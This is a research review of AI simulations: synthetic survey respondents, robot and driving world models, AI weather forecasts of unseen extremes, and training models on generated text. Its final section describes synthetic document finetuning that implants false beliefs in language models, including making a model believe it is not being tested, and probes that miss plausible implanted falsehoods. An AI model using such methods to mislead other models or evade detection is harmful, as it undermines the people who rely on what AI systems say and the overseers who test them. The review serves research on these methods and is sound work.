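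Part of the problem is how researchers ask the question. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested models that had been further trained to follow requests. In one test, a model had to pick answer A or B, and it picked A in all 200 attempts. When asked instead for the distribution of answers, it correctly gave 70% for A and 30% for B. So a model may contain information about the minority view that never appears in its individual answers.

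Pew's researchers acknowledge that asking a model for overall percentages is generally more accurate than using twins. They used twins anyway because separate estimates for men, women and the whole country might not add up, while a complete set of individual answers always does. Researchers therefore have to choose between more accurate overall percentages and data they can break down consistently by group.

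Even when the data can be broken down by group, the differences between groups may be wrong. Pew's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) reports that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate these differences. In Mother Jones' *Polling has an AI respondent problem* (2026), the political scientist James Bisbee suggests that this happens because partisans write so much of the text on the internet. The same article describes work by Cornell researcher Angelina Wang, who found that models portray marginalised groups as outsiders see them.

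In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) measured such distortions and tried to reduce them. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, using an existing protocol that covered their life stories and views. The participants then completed surveys, economic games and five experiments, and repeated them two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 simulates each participant from different amounts of information, without seeing the answers it has to predict.

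When the model had only demographic details, its answers varied 70% as much as real people's (measured by the standard deviation). The average correlation between a person's attitudes and their political ideology was 0.57, more than twice the real figure of 0.26. With the interviews and other survey answers in the prompt, the spread rose to 87% of the real one and the correlation fell to 0.38. Despite this large improvement, a researcher using these data would still overestimate how closely Americans' opinions follow ideology.

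Differences between countries are also hard to reproduce. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites a study in which adding the country's name to the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52 in a large European survey. Even at 0.52, the simulated averages account for only about a quarter of the variation between countries.

### Individuals

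Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 descriptions of real people and had it predict how each person voted. The predictions matched the actual votes in 85 to 89% of cases, but the descriptions included the person's party, and accuracy depended heavily on it. For strong partisans, accuracy was 97% in all three elections. For people who leaned towards neither party, it was 59%, 62% and 53%, not much better than tossing a coin. Argyle and colleagues did not claim that the method could simulate a particular person.

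Park and colleagues tested this with questions from the General Social Survey, a standard US survey of attitudes. Simulations given only demographic details chose the same answer as the real person 60.4% of the time. Always choosing the sample's most common answer would have scored 59.3%, so these simulations captured almost nothing that made a person different from the majority. The interviews raised accuracy to 69.4%, and adding other survey answers raised it to 72.8%. When asked again two weeks later, the participants repeated their own answers only 79.5% of the time.

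An earlier version of the study became known for a "relative accuracy" of 85%, which is the simulation's accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. The best simulations now score 92% by that measure, but always choosing the most common answer scores 75%, so they improve on this trivial method by only 17 percentage points.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), by Peng and colleagues, was less favourable to digital twins. Park and colleagues repeated several of its tests and found that a simulation built from demographics agreed with a simulated generic respondent 75% of the time, and with the real person only 61% of the time. A simulation built with interviews and survey answers was closer to the real person, agreeing with them 73% of the time and with the generic respondent 64% of the time.

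Some of this success came from looking up answers in the interviews, which directly answered about one in ten of the scored questions and gave the model grounds to infer answers to about four in ten more. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. An inferred answer like this is higher-order evidence in Parker's sense, because it spells out an implication of what the person already told the interviewer.

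The extra information didn't help with economic games, in which participants decided how to divide or invest real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations missed people's choices by 0.27 on average with demographics alone and by 0.29 with the extra information added. Predicting the average choice for everybody missed by 0.28. The simulated players came closer than real ones to maximising their earnings. So a twin that predicts someone's stated opinions fairly well may still be poor evidence of how they would behave when money is at stake.

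### Experiments

Simulations have been good at predicting which messages or treatments will have a larger effect. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants and 469 measured effects. GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version with slightly different data, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85. The researchers also tested predictions on 15 megastudies, which compare many treatments at once. The correlations were lower, but about as high as those of pooled expert forecasts.

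Other studies found that simulations do worse on more complicated effects. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) repeated 156 published experiments with three models. The models reproduced 73 to 81% of the main effects, such as an apology reducing anger, but only 46 to 63% of the interactions, such as an apology working better on friends than on strangers.

In all these studies, the simulated effects were too large. Steve Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, estimates that GPT-4 overstated the effects in the 70 experiments by a factor of around two. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues ran, the median overestimate was a factor of 8.2 with demographic prompts and 4.9 with the richest prompts.

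This matters if researchers use simulated effects to decide how many participants to recruit. In a simple comparison of two groups, the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. If a simulation predicts an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, researchers need about 100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the real effect is 0.2, they need about 400 per group, and with only 100 their chance of detecting it is about 29%. They might then abandon a treatment that works.

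Further training can improve predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from participants in 210 experiments. On studies not in the training data, their best model's predictions were 36% closer to the distributions of human answers.

### Why past success may not carry over

A model could reproduce an experiment because its training data included the published results. This is a serious concern for the 156 experiments, which came from top journals. Ashokkumar and colleagues checked for this by separately analyzing studies that had not been published or posted by the time GPT-4's training data ended. The correlations stayed high, which is good evidence that memorization was not the main reason for the model's success. But these were text-based experiments on Americans, so they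 are weaker evidence about other countries or about what people do outside surveys.

Simulated respondents can also miss changes in opinion. Pew's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) compares real and simulated approval of President Trump. Real approval fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April, while simulated approval was 46% both times. The simulation matched Democrats closely, but in April simulated approval among Republicans was 88%, compared with the real figure of 69%. Republicans' real approval had last been that high in early 2025, so validating the method against polls from that time would not have revealed that it would later fail.

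Another danger is that researchers will adjust a simulation until it matches the data they have. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four decisions: which model to use, its temperature or reasoning effort, how much demographic detail to provide, and how to present the answer scale. Even three options for each decision would give 81 possible versions. If a researcher tries them all on one survey and reports the best, its success will be partly luck, and the next survey may need a different version. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared a faster and a slower method using GPT 5.4. The faster one was at least as good, but the results of both differed meaningfully from the human samples.

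The computer scientist Ben Recht asks whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast (Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*). If it is a forecast, there is nothing wrong with using a model, because anyone can check the result against the vote count. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that simulated data missed the winning margin by 8.3 points across 14 races, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls. Fourteen races are too few to settle which method is better, but simulations can build a track record as more elections are counted. No count will ever be made of how many adults approve of the president today, so the only way to check a simulated approval figure is to ask real people.

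### Using real answers to correct simulated ones

If researchers have to ask real people anyway, they can use those answers to correct the simulation. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Suppose a pollster has descriptions of 10,000 randomly chosen adults and wants to know how many support a new law. A model answers for all of them, and 60% of its answers are yes. The pollster also asks a random 400 of these adults, and 55% say yes. For the same 400 people, 62% of the model's answers were yes, so it overstated support by 7 points. The corrected estimate is the simulated average plus the average error:

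0.60 + (0.55 − 0.62) = 0.53

This removes the model's bias, whatever its cause, as long as the 400 respondents are a random sample of the same population and answer the same question.

The estimate is 2 points lower than the 55% from the real answers alone because the model gave a larger share of yes answers for the 400 than for the 10,000. If the model predicts people's answers reasonably well, this suggests that the 400 happened to include slightly too many supporters, and lowering the estimate corrects for that. If its answers have little to do with what people think, the 2-point change is just noise.

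We can calculate how much the simulation helps. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

SE = √( s²_diff / 400 + s²_sim / 10,000 )

where s²_sim is the variance of the simulated answers and s²_diff is the variance of the difference between a person's real and simulated answers. If s_real and s_sim are the standard deviations of the two sets of answers and ρ is their correlation, then

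s²_diff = s²_real + s²_sim − 2ρ × s_real × s_sim

For yes-or-no answers, the variance is the share of yes answers times the share of no answers, so it is about 0.25 for the real answers and 0.24 for the simulated ones. This gives the following results:

| | Standard error | Equivalent number of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Real answers alone | 2.5 points | 400 |
| Simulation added, ρ = 0.8 | 1.6 points | about 930 |
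| Simulation added, ρ = 0.2 | 3.1 points | about 250 |

In this example, a good simulation more than doubles the value of the survey, while a poor one wastes the equivalent of 150 interviews. The correlation has to be above about 0.5 for the simulation to help.

The pollster can avoid this loss by giving the simulation a weight w between 0 and 1:

0.55 + w × (0.60 − 0.62)

With w = 0, the pollster ignores the simulation, and with w = 1, the result is the same as before. If the correlation is 0.2, the best weight is also about 0.2, and the standard error is 2.4 points, slightly smaller than with real answers alone. If the correlation is 0.8, the best weight is about 0.8 and the standard error is 1.5 points. A badly chosen weight on a poor simulation gives a worse estimate than real answers alone, but the pollster can estimate the correlation from the 400 people who have both kinds of answer.

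The best prompted simulations may not help much. For yes-or-no questions, Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.76 between the opinions assumed to underlie the simulated and real answers. For evenly split questions, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55 between the answers themselves. With the best weight, the pollster's standard error would be about 2.1 points, equivalent to asking about 560 people instead of 400. But these simulations require interviewing each of the 10,000 people, which would cost $600,000 at the $60 per participant that Park and colleagues paid. The interviews would be worth the money only if the pollster could reuse them for many different questions.

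The same idea works for experiments. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) consider simulated answers an unreliable replacement for people and study using them as additional measurements in experiments with real participants. They work out when several estimators that use simulated answers this way improve precision, and provide software that helps researchers divide a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions.

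### Pilot studies and the case against simulation

Argyle and colleagues recommend simulated respondents for pilot studies, partly because they are cheap. Generating the data for one of their own studies cost $29. Ashokkumar and colleagues say they could also help select treatments and identify published effects that need replication. According to Bickley, Ashokkumar and colleagues found that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. In a 2025 Stanford University article, researcher Jacy Anthis says another year of work could improve simulations substantially.

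In all these uses, researchers still run the final test on real people, so if a simulation wrongly predicts that a message will work, the experiment will probably show that it doesn't. But if the simulation wrongly predicts that a message will have no effect, researchers may never test it, and so never discover the mistake. Because simulations represent some groups poorly, this could happen most often with ideas that would appeal to people outside the mainstream. Researchers could guard against it by also testing a few ideas that the simulation ranked low.

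*The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research* (Rossi, Harrison and Shklovski, 2024) raises a more basic objection. A wrong model can still be useful if we know how and why it is wrong, but researchers usually can't inspect a language model's training data to find out. This matters most when they are trying to explain why people behave as they do. A pollster who only wants a percentage can measure the model's error by comparing its answers with real people's, without knowing the cause. The paper also criticises researchers who explain simulated behaviour as though the agents had feelings, for example by writing that a post "upset" them.

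Other objections would remain even if simulations became very accurate. Bisbee considers it wrong in principle to use simulated humans to study real ones. Skarpelis points out that researchers can extract a group's perspective from a model without giving anyone in the group a chance to resist. Deane (2026) explains in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that Pew does not use AI to create or model public opinion in its own polls. Survey respondents can also raise something nobody thought to ask about. A driver might mention a dangerous signal at a particular station, and a simulated driver could not know about it unless someone had already written it down.

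## Can tests in an AI-generated world show how the real one behaves?

Like pollsters, engineers and weather forecasters use simulations because real trials are slow and expensive. Some trials would also be dangerous, such as letting a new robot handle a knife next to someone's hand. But physical simulations are often easier to check than simulated opinions, because someone can compare them with the same scene set up with real objects, or with the weather that follows.

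### Predicting the next moment

A learned world model takes the recent states of a scene, together with an action, and predicts the next state. In robotics the states are usually camera images. The program that controls the robot, called a policy, looks at the images and chooses a movement. The world model generates the images that should follow, the policy reacts to those, and so on:

a_t = π(o_t, instruction)

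o_{t+1} is drawn from M(o_1, …, o_t, a_t)

Here o_t is what the cameras show at step t, a_t is the movement, π is the policy and M is the world model. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) describes this loop and proposes judging a world model mainly by how strongly policies' success rates in its generated video correlate with their success rates on real robots.

Weather models of this kind don't take an action as input. FourCastNet uses the current values of 20 atmospheric variables across the globe to predict their values six hours later. It then uses that prediction as its next input, so a five-day forecast requires 20 steps. In any model that works this way, an error at one step becomes part of the input to the next.

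A traditional simulator's equations are based on physical laws that, as far as physicists know, also hold for storms stronger than any on record, though the simulator's approximations sometimes fail. A learned model has no such equations. Unless its makers add constraints, it may not conserve energy, and a cup hidden behind a hand may be gone when the hand moves away.

### Robots in generated video

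*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compares generated video with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The team trained the video generator Veo 2 further on robot recordings so that it could predict what four cameras would show as a robot moved its two arms. They then tested eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in the simulation and on real robots. Each generated episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether the robot had succeeded.

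The simulation ranked the eight versions accurately, but the success rates it predicted were too low. The team also used an image editor to change the scenes, then built the changed scenes with real props. For the best policy, the simulation correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would reduce success the least, a new background would reduce it more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up would reduce it the most. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, but that figure is imprecise because there were only a few types of change to compare.

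The team also searched for dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, someone asked the robot to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first moving a pair of scissors out of the way. When the team rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. Searching for dangers requires relatively little trust in the simulation, because a single real test can confirm a suspected problem. A simulation that shows no problem is much weaker evidence of safety. The video model had trouble depicting contact with small objects, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

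Several later world models had the opposite bias and made tasks too easy. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between generated and real success rates across 12 pairs of policy and task. But on the best-fit line, a policy that really succeeded 10% of the time would score about 19% in the generated world. It would have scored 26% before the developers added recordings of failed attempts to the training data. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that ordinary world models often showed a robot completing a task after its grasp had failed. A plausible reason is that most robot recordings show successful demonstrations, so the models were trained on few failures. *DreamTrue*'s extra training reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, but that error was measured against a physics simulator, not real robots.

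*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.983 across six policies. In that test, the world model received the first image and all the movements recorded in a session, then predicted what happened. This is easier than running a policy inside the simulation, because the policy never has to react to a flawed image. The movements may also reveal the result. For example, a robot that reaches for the same cup twice probably missed it the first time.

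### Driving through scenes nobody recorded

The driverless car company Waymo (2026) describes a world model that generates both camera images and lidar, the laser measurements its cars use to judge distance. The model is adapted from Genie 3, which Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos, so it can depict things Waymo's own cars have never encountered, such as a tornado, an elephant or a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. Engineers can change a scene with a written request, rearrange the road and other traffic, or replay a real drive with the car making a different choice, for example to see whether it could safely have gone ahead where it gave way.

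Waymo's announcement gives no figures comparing simulated outcomes with real ones. How hard such a comparison would be depends on what is being tested. Testing whether the car recognises an elephant only requires the generated elephant to produce realistic sensor data, which engineers could check by recording a real one. Testing whether the car would avoid the elephant also requires realistic movement. Other drivers' reactions are harder to check, because if the real car gave way to another driver, no recording shows how that driver would have reacted if the car had gone ahead.

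Simulation is most useful for events that are too rare or dangerous to test in reality, but these are also the events with the least data for checking a simulation. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver when it announced the model. Suppose some type of serious crash happens once every 100 million miles on average. Waymo would expect two in that distance, with a 14% chance of none. Even exactly two crashes would be only weak evidence against a simulator that put the rate at half or twice its true value.

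Correcting the simulation with real results, as a pollster can with real answers, doesn't solve this problem. If a robot fails once in a thousand attempts, 500 real trials have a 61% chance of including no failures. The engineers would then have no real failure to compare with the simulated ones.

### Hiding the strongest storms from a weather model

Weather researchers have decades of global records, so they can remove the extremes from a model's training data and test whether it can still predict them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that it is missing from the record. AI weather models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than the best physics-based ones, so scientists hope to use them to generate very long artificial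 records and count the gray swans in them. That works only if the models can produce events stronger than any in their training data.

The training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. The researchers measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They prepared five versions of the data for 1979 to 2015:

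- the full record;
- the record without any moment at which pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data;
- the record with a quarter of the data removed at random, but with all the strong cyclones kept;
- the record without strong cyclones in the Western Pacific;
- the record without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

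The researchers trained five models on each version, each starting from different random parameters, and tested them on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the highest class. In ERA5, Category 5 corresponds to a pressure below about 970 hPa.

One of the 20 was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour in one day in 2023. The models trained on strong cyclones forecast this fairly well, though about a day late, and almost all their forecasts had the storm's pressure falling below 970 hPa. The models trained without them predicted that Lee would weaken at first, and their forecast pressures stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. The other test storms gave the same result. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in their training data, the models trained without strong cyclones predicted that it would weaken. A few of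 their forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because the calculation was becoming unstable and about to break down.

Models trained without a random quarter of the data did about as well as those trained on the full record, so the smaller amount of data did not cause the failure. The failing models had also been trained on pressures this low, because their data included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. But those storms get their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones are driven by heat released as water vapour condenses, and training on one kind apparently did not help the models with the other.

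The usual tests would have missed the failure. The models trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of the Category 5 storms. Their forecasts gave no sign that anything was wrong. A coastal town relying on them would have prepared for a Category 3 hurricane and been hit by a Category 5.

Removing strong cyclones from only one ocean hurt the forecasts much less. The models trained without those in the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic still forecast that every test storm there would strengthen, and many of their forecasts had pressures well below 970 hPa. In the Western Pacific, they did about as well as the full models on 3 of the 13 test storms. So these models could apply what they had learned about strong cyclones in one ocean to another, but could not extrapolate from weak cyclones to strong ones.

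Even the successful models had not fully learned the physics. In a real cyclone, the wind and the pressure differences roughly balance in a known way. In forecasts from both the full models and those trained without strong cyclones, this balance failed within about 200 kilometres of the centre. A good forecast of a storm's strength therefore does not prove that the rest of the simulated storm is realistic.

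The experiment covered one model and one type of extreme weather. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness because they learn in a similar way, but they have not shown this. They suggest adding strong cyclones from physics-based simulations to the training data. Adding cyclones that the AI model generated itself would be less promising, since models trained repeatedly on their own output tend to lose rare cases.

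### What later weather models have changed

In April 2024, Dubai had 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, nearly twice the 12-hour maximum of 33 mm that ERA5 had recorded there during the training period. Yet the AI model GraphCast predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, 2026) think it had learned from similar storms elsewhere, some with even heavier rain. To test this, they trained GraphCast further on altered data that limited rainfall in those storms to 30 mm. Its forecast for Dubai dropped to just over 30 mm, while its global accuracy hardly changed. This shows that the forecast depends on what the model learns about storms elsewhere. However, this test is harder to interpret than the cyclone experiment, because the altered data taught GraphCast something false about such storms instead of leaving them out.

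Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested AI models on a much larger set of events in which heat, cold or wind broke the local record for that month. The events came from 2018 and 2020, and included 162,751 heat records in 2020 (one heat wave can break records in many places). Most of the AI models forecast ordinary temperatures better than the European weather centre's physics-based model, and all of them forecast ordinary winds better. But the physics-based model forecast the record-breaking events better at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken.

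Those AI models give a single forecast, which tends to average over possible outcomes and smooth out the peaks. Newer ones generate many different forecasts from the same starting point. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that one of them, FGN, predicted cyclone positions better than the European centre's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But it still underestimated the strongest winds.

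Better training data have since reduced that problem. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, trained a model on global weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones that includes their peak winds. Its three-day wind forecasts were on average 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised US physics-based hurricane model. Its five-day position forecasts missed by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for the European ensemble. AI models can therefore be very good at forecasting strong cyclones. However, the training data included the strongest storms, so these results do not show that AI models can forecast a cyclone stronger than any they have seen.

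In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) did withhold the extremes when training StormGen, a model that generates hourly rainfall over southeast Texas, and their result looks much more favourable. They removed 96 storm sequences with the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, then gave the trained model the first hours of each. For a typical withheld storm, 34% of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its real duration and its peak intensity.

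This does not contradict the cyclone experiment, because FourCastNet had to work out from the weather whether a storm would become extreme, whereas Tsao and colleagues told StormGen to produce one. Their result is good evidence that StormGen can depict storms beyond its training data, but not that it can predict when or how often such storms happen. Tsao and colleagues recommend treating the generated storms as scenarios, not as extra years of record. A city could use them to look for weaknesses in its flood defences, but not to estimate the chance of a flood.

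*Extremes on Rewind* (2026) describes a model that can generate a thousand 66-hour weather sequences that all end in the same event, such as Hurricane Ian. Some may not be physically realistic, so planners would need to check a sequence before relying on it.

### Is it enough to know which system is better?

Developers often only want to know which of two systems to use, and a simulation can rank them correctly even if its estimated success rates are wrong. If two policies actually succeed 10% and 20% of the time, *ProWorld*'s fitted line would give them rates of about 19% and 27%. Both are too high, but the better policy still ranks higher.

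Comparing two policies in a simulation works only if its errors affect both similarly. Suppose policy A succeeds 70% of the time and fails by going to the wrong object, which the simulation depicts correctly. Policy B succeeds 60% of the time and fails by dropping things, but the simulation shows half of those drops as successes. In the simulation, A scores 70% and B scores 80%, so the developers choose the worse policy. *DreamTrue*'s false successes after failed grasps show this is a realistic danger.

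Policies with similar success rates are also harder to rank than the published correlations suggest, because those correlations usually come from policies with very different success rates. When Choromanski and colleagues tested unfamiliar objects, all the policies did badly and the simulation had more trouble telling them apart. The real-world results can also be imprecise. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 using 20 real trials per policy. For a policy that succeeds half the time, a success rate measured over 20 trials has a standard error of 11 percentage points. A simulation that is accurate on one task may not be accurate on another. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared six world models on sweeping up trash and collecting clothes, and found that the most accurate one depended on the task and on what the researchers measured.

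For rare failures, ranking systems by safety may be no easier than estimating their failure rates. Suppose one driving system crashes once in 100,000 trips and another once in a million. The second is ten times safer, but a simulator that added one false crash per 100,000 trips to the second system's record alone would rank it below the first. Ranking also fails when a model's predictions level off. The FourCastNet models trained without strong cyclones made Category 5 storms look like Category 3, so they would have been little help in deciding which of two approaching hurricanes was more dangerous.

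Ranking works much better when a physics-based model produces the events and the AI only chooses which simulations to continue. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) tested this on heat waves in PlaSim, a climate model simple enough to run 50,000 times for comparison. They trained an AI model on 100 years of PlaSim's output. On its own, the AI model misjudged how often heat waves of a given severity occur, even those expected every few decades.

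They then started 400 PlaSim simulations and regularly used the AI model to forecast which were heading for a heat wave. They copied the simulations most likely to produce one and stopped others, giving each copy less weight so that the copying would not inflate the final probabilities. This method accurately estimated the frequency of heat waves so severe that PlaSim produces them only once in 50,000 years. For the rarest events, it could take about a hundredth of the computing needed to run PlaSim without the AI model's forecasts.

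The AI model's mistakes mostly waste computing time here, because every heat wave still comes from PlaSim's equations. But a poor ranking can still distort the results. When the researchers ranked the simulations by current temperature instead, the method missed the most severe heat waves and wrongly suggested an upper limit on their intensity. The researchers did not examine whether PlaSim's rare heat waves are as frequent as real ones. The ERA5 data used to train most AI weather models go back only to 1979, far too short a period to check an estimated frequency of once in 50,000 years.

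## Do models come to believe the generated text they are trained on?

GraphCast predicted much less rain for Dubai after researchers trained it further on altered records that understated the rain in similar storms elsewhere. It had no way to detect that the records were false. Language models trained on generated text have the same problem. Developers can use the same method to teach a model the contents of real documents and to teach it falsehoods.

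### Why training does not separate reports from inventions

Training reduces a language model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each document. The loss is calculated the same way for an encyclopaedia article, a novel or a page that another model made up, regardless of who wrote the document or whether it is true.

Suppose 100 web pages give the year in which a bridge opened. Ninety say 1932 and ten say 1935, and nothing else in the text distinguishes the two groups. The model gets the lowest loss by giving 1932 a probability of 90%. If somebody adds 900 generated pages that say 1935, the model should instead give 1935 a probability of 91%. Each generated page counts as much as a page by someone who looked up the date, even if all 900 repeat one program's mistake.

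A model can use context to learn when to predict each date. If every page with 1935 is about a novel in which the bridge appears, the model can learn to predict 1935 after text of that kind and 1932 elsewhere. But when a user just asks when the bridge opened, the question contains no such clue, and the loss doesn't determine which date the model will give, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

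### What "believe" means here

A model might answer 1935 only because it has memorised a sentence. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, therefore use stricter tests of belief. They check whether a model uses a claim in tasks where it matters only indirectly, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for true statements learned in ordinary training.

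One of their false claims is that cakes should bake at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. A model that believes this in their sense will use 450 °F when writing code for a smart oven, allow for hotter ovens when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, and defend the figure against someone who points out contradictions. Researchers can run these tests without deciding whether a model has convictions as people do.

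They also help distinguish belief from playing along. When Slocum and colleagues put a false claim in a model's prompt, the model often used it in later tasks but abandoned it under pressure.

### Learning true facts from restatements

In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) wanted to teach a model the contents of 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens in total. Models usually need to be trained on a fact in many different forms before they can recall it reliably, but a small collection may state each fact only once.

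The researchers had GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in each text. They then gave it the text again with two or three items from the list and asked how those items were related. Repeating this for many combinations produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times as many as in the original texts. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, on the generated text, then asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the originals without letting it consult them.

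Training on the generated text raised the model's accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%. Letting the original model look up relevant passages while answering raised accuracy to 60.4%, so the gain from training was about 80% as large. Training on the original texts alone made the model worse. Simple paraphrases helped less than the generated text, and their benefit grew more slowly as the researchers added more.

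GPT-4 might have contributed facts it already knew about these texts, but that probably doesn't explain the whole result. Without access to the texts, GPT-4 scored only 51.3%, less than the small model scored after training.

Yang and colleagues conclude that their method "rearranges" knowledge rather than creating it. For example, if one passage connects a dentist to a town and another connects the town to a scandal, a generated document can state the link between the dentist and the scandal. In their mathematical model of the process, accuracy levels off once the generator has written out every connection that the original passages imply.

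### Learning false facts in the same way

Synthetic document finetuning, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2025, also turns a short source into a large and varied collection of documents, but the source is false. (Finetuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset.) Developers could use the method to make a model believe that nobody is testing it, and then see how it behaves.

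Slocum and colleagues started with a description of a world in which a false claim is true. A model then planned, wrote and revised news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents that might exist in that world. For each claim, the researchers finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Generating the documents cost about $80 per claim.

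The method worked well for most of the 24 false claims the researchers tested. The finetuned models used the claims in practical tasks and in estimates several steps removed from them. The models usually kept to the claims even after the researchers told them that their training had included something false and to reason from first principles. In debates with another model, they often tried to persuade their opponent.

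When the researchers used more kinds of document but kept the total at 40,000, the models applied the false claim much more widely, though their answers to direct questions hardly changed.

The original model's knowledge offered some protection. Claims that contradicted basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, took more documents to instill, and the resulting beliefs were less robust. A model trained on the gravity claim used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as wrong when asked to find errors in a text. For most measures, the probability the original model assigned to the false answer explained roughly 60% of the variation in how well the method worked. So a model is most vulnerable to plausible errors, which are also the ones people are least likely to notice in generated text.

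Evidence from the model's internal activity was more mixed. The researchers used probes, simple classifiers that try to distinguish true from false statements by the model's activity while it processes them. Standard probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true. Probes trained specifically to detect implanted falsehoods identified most of them but missed the most plausible ones, including every claim about events after the original model's training data ended. Even a successful probe may be detecting something other than disbelief, such as traces of the words of surprise that the generated documents used unusually often.

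Asking a model to think harder did not reliably help either. Slocum and colleagues had a reasoning model take up to 30 steps before answering and told it to look for contradictions, but it rarely changed its position partway through. A user who asks such a model to double-check a baking temperature therefore learns little if it repeats "450", and would need to check a cookbook or test the temperature in an oven.

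Implanting one falsehood in a model can also make it worse at telling real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including Hogwarts and a river the researchers had made up. Models finetuned on documents about a single false claim became worse at this, but their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same, so ordinary benchmarks could miss the damage.

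### Can models learn to discount unreliable sources?

People protect themselves from false claims partly by considering who made them. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that a model can learn to do something similar without being told to (*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, 2023).

In one experiment, researchers trained a model on questions about famous people, but replaced each name with a random string such as "xyz". Separate training items defined each string as a famous person, and each definition began with one of two random tags. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers, so if one defined xyz as Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". Definitions with the unreliable tag never matched the answers.

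They then trained the model on definitions of new strings, again with both tags but this time without questions. The model answered questions about the new strings better if their definitions had the reliable tag. Nothing in the second round of training rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, so the first round must have changed how it learned from text with each tag.

The effect was small, and the researchers demonstrated it only on artificial datasets. In one test, definitions with an unfamiliar third tag worked better than those with the reliable tag, a result the researchers could not explain. When the tags were accurate only 95% of the time, the model also absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one.

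The model could learn which tag to trust only because the training data also contained correct answers. On the web, a model can compare a source mainly with other text. The 900 generated pages about the bridge would all agree with one another, so this kind of learning might even favour them.

*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that models that process both images and text associate the eight news outlets it studied with different levels of credibility. But models may not use such information about sources when they train on new text. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their false documents to cite credible institutions, fictional institutions or none, and the models absorbed the claims about equally well. The models absorbed the claims somewhat less well when everyday language replaced technical language.

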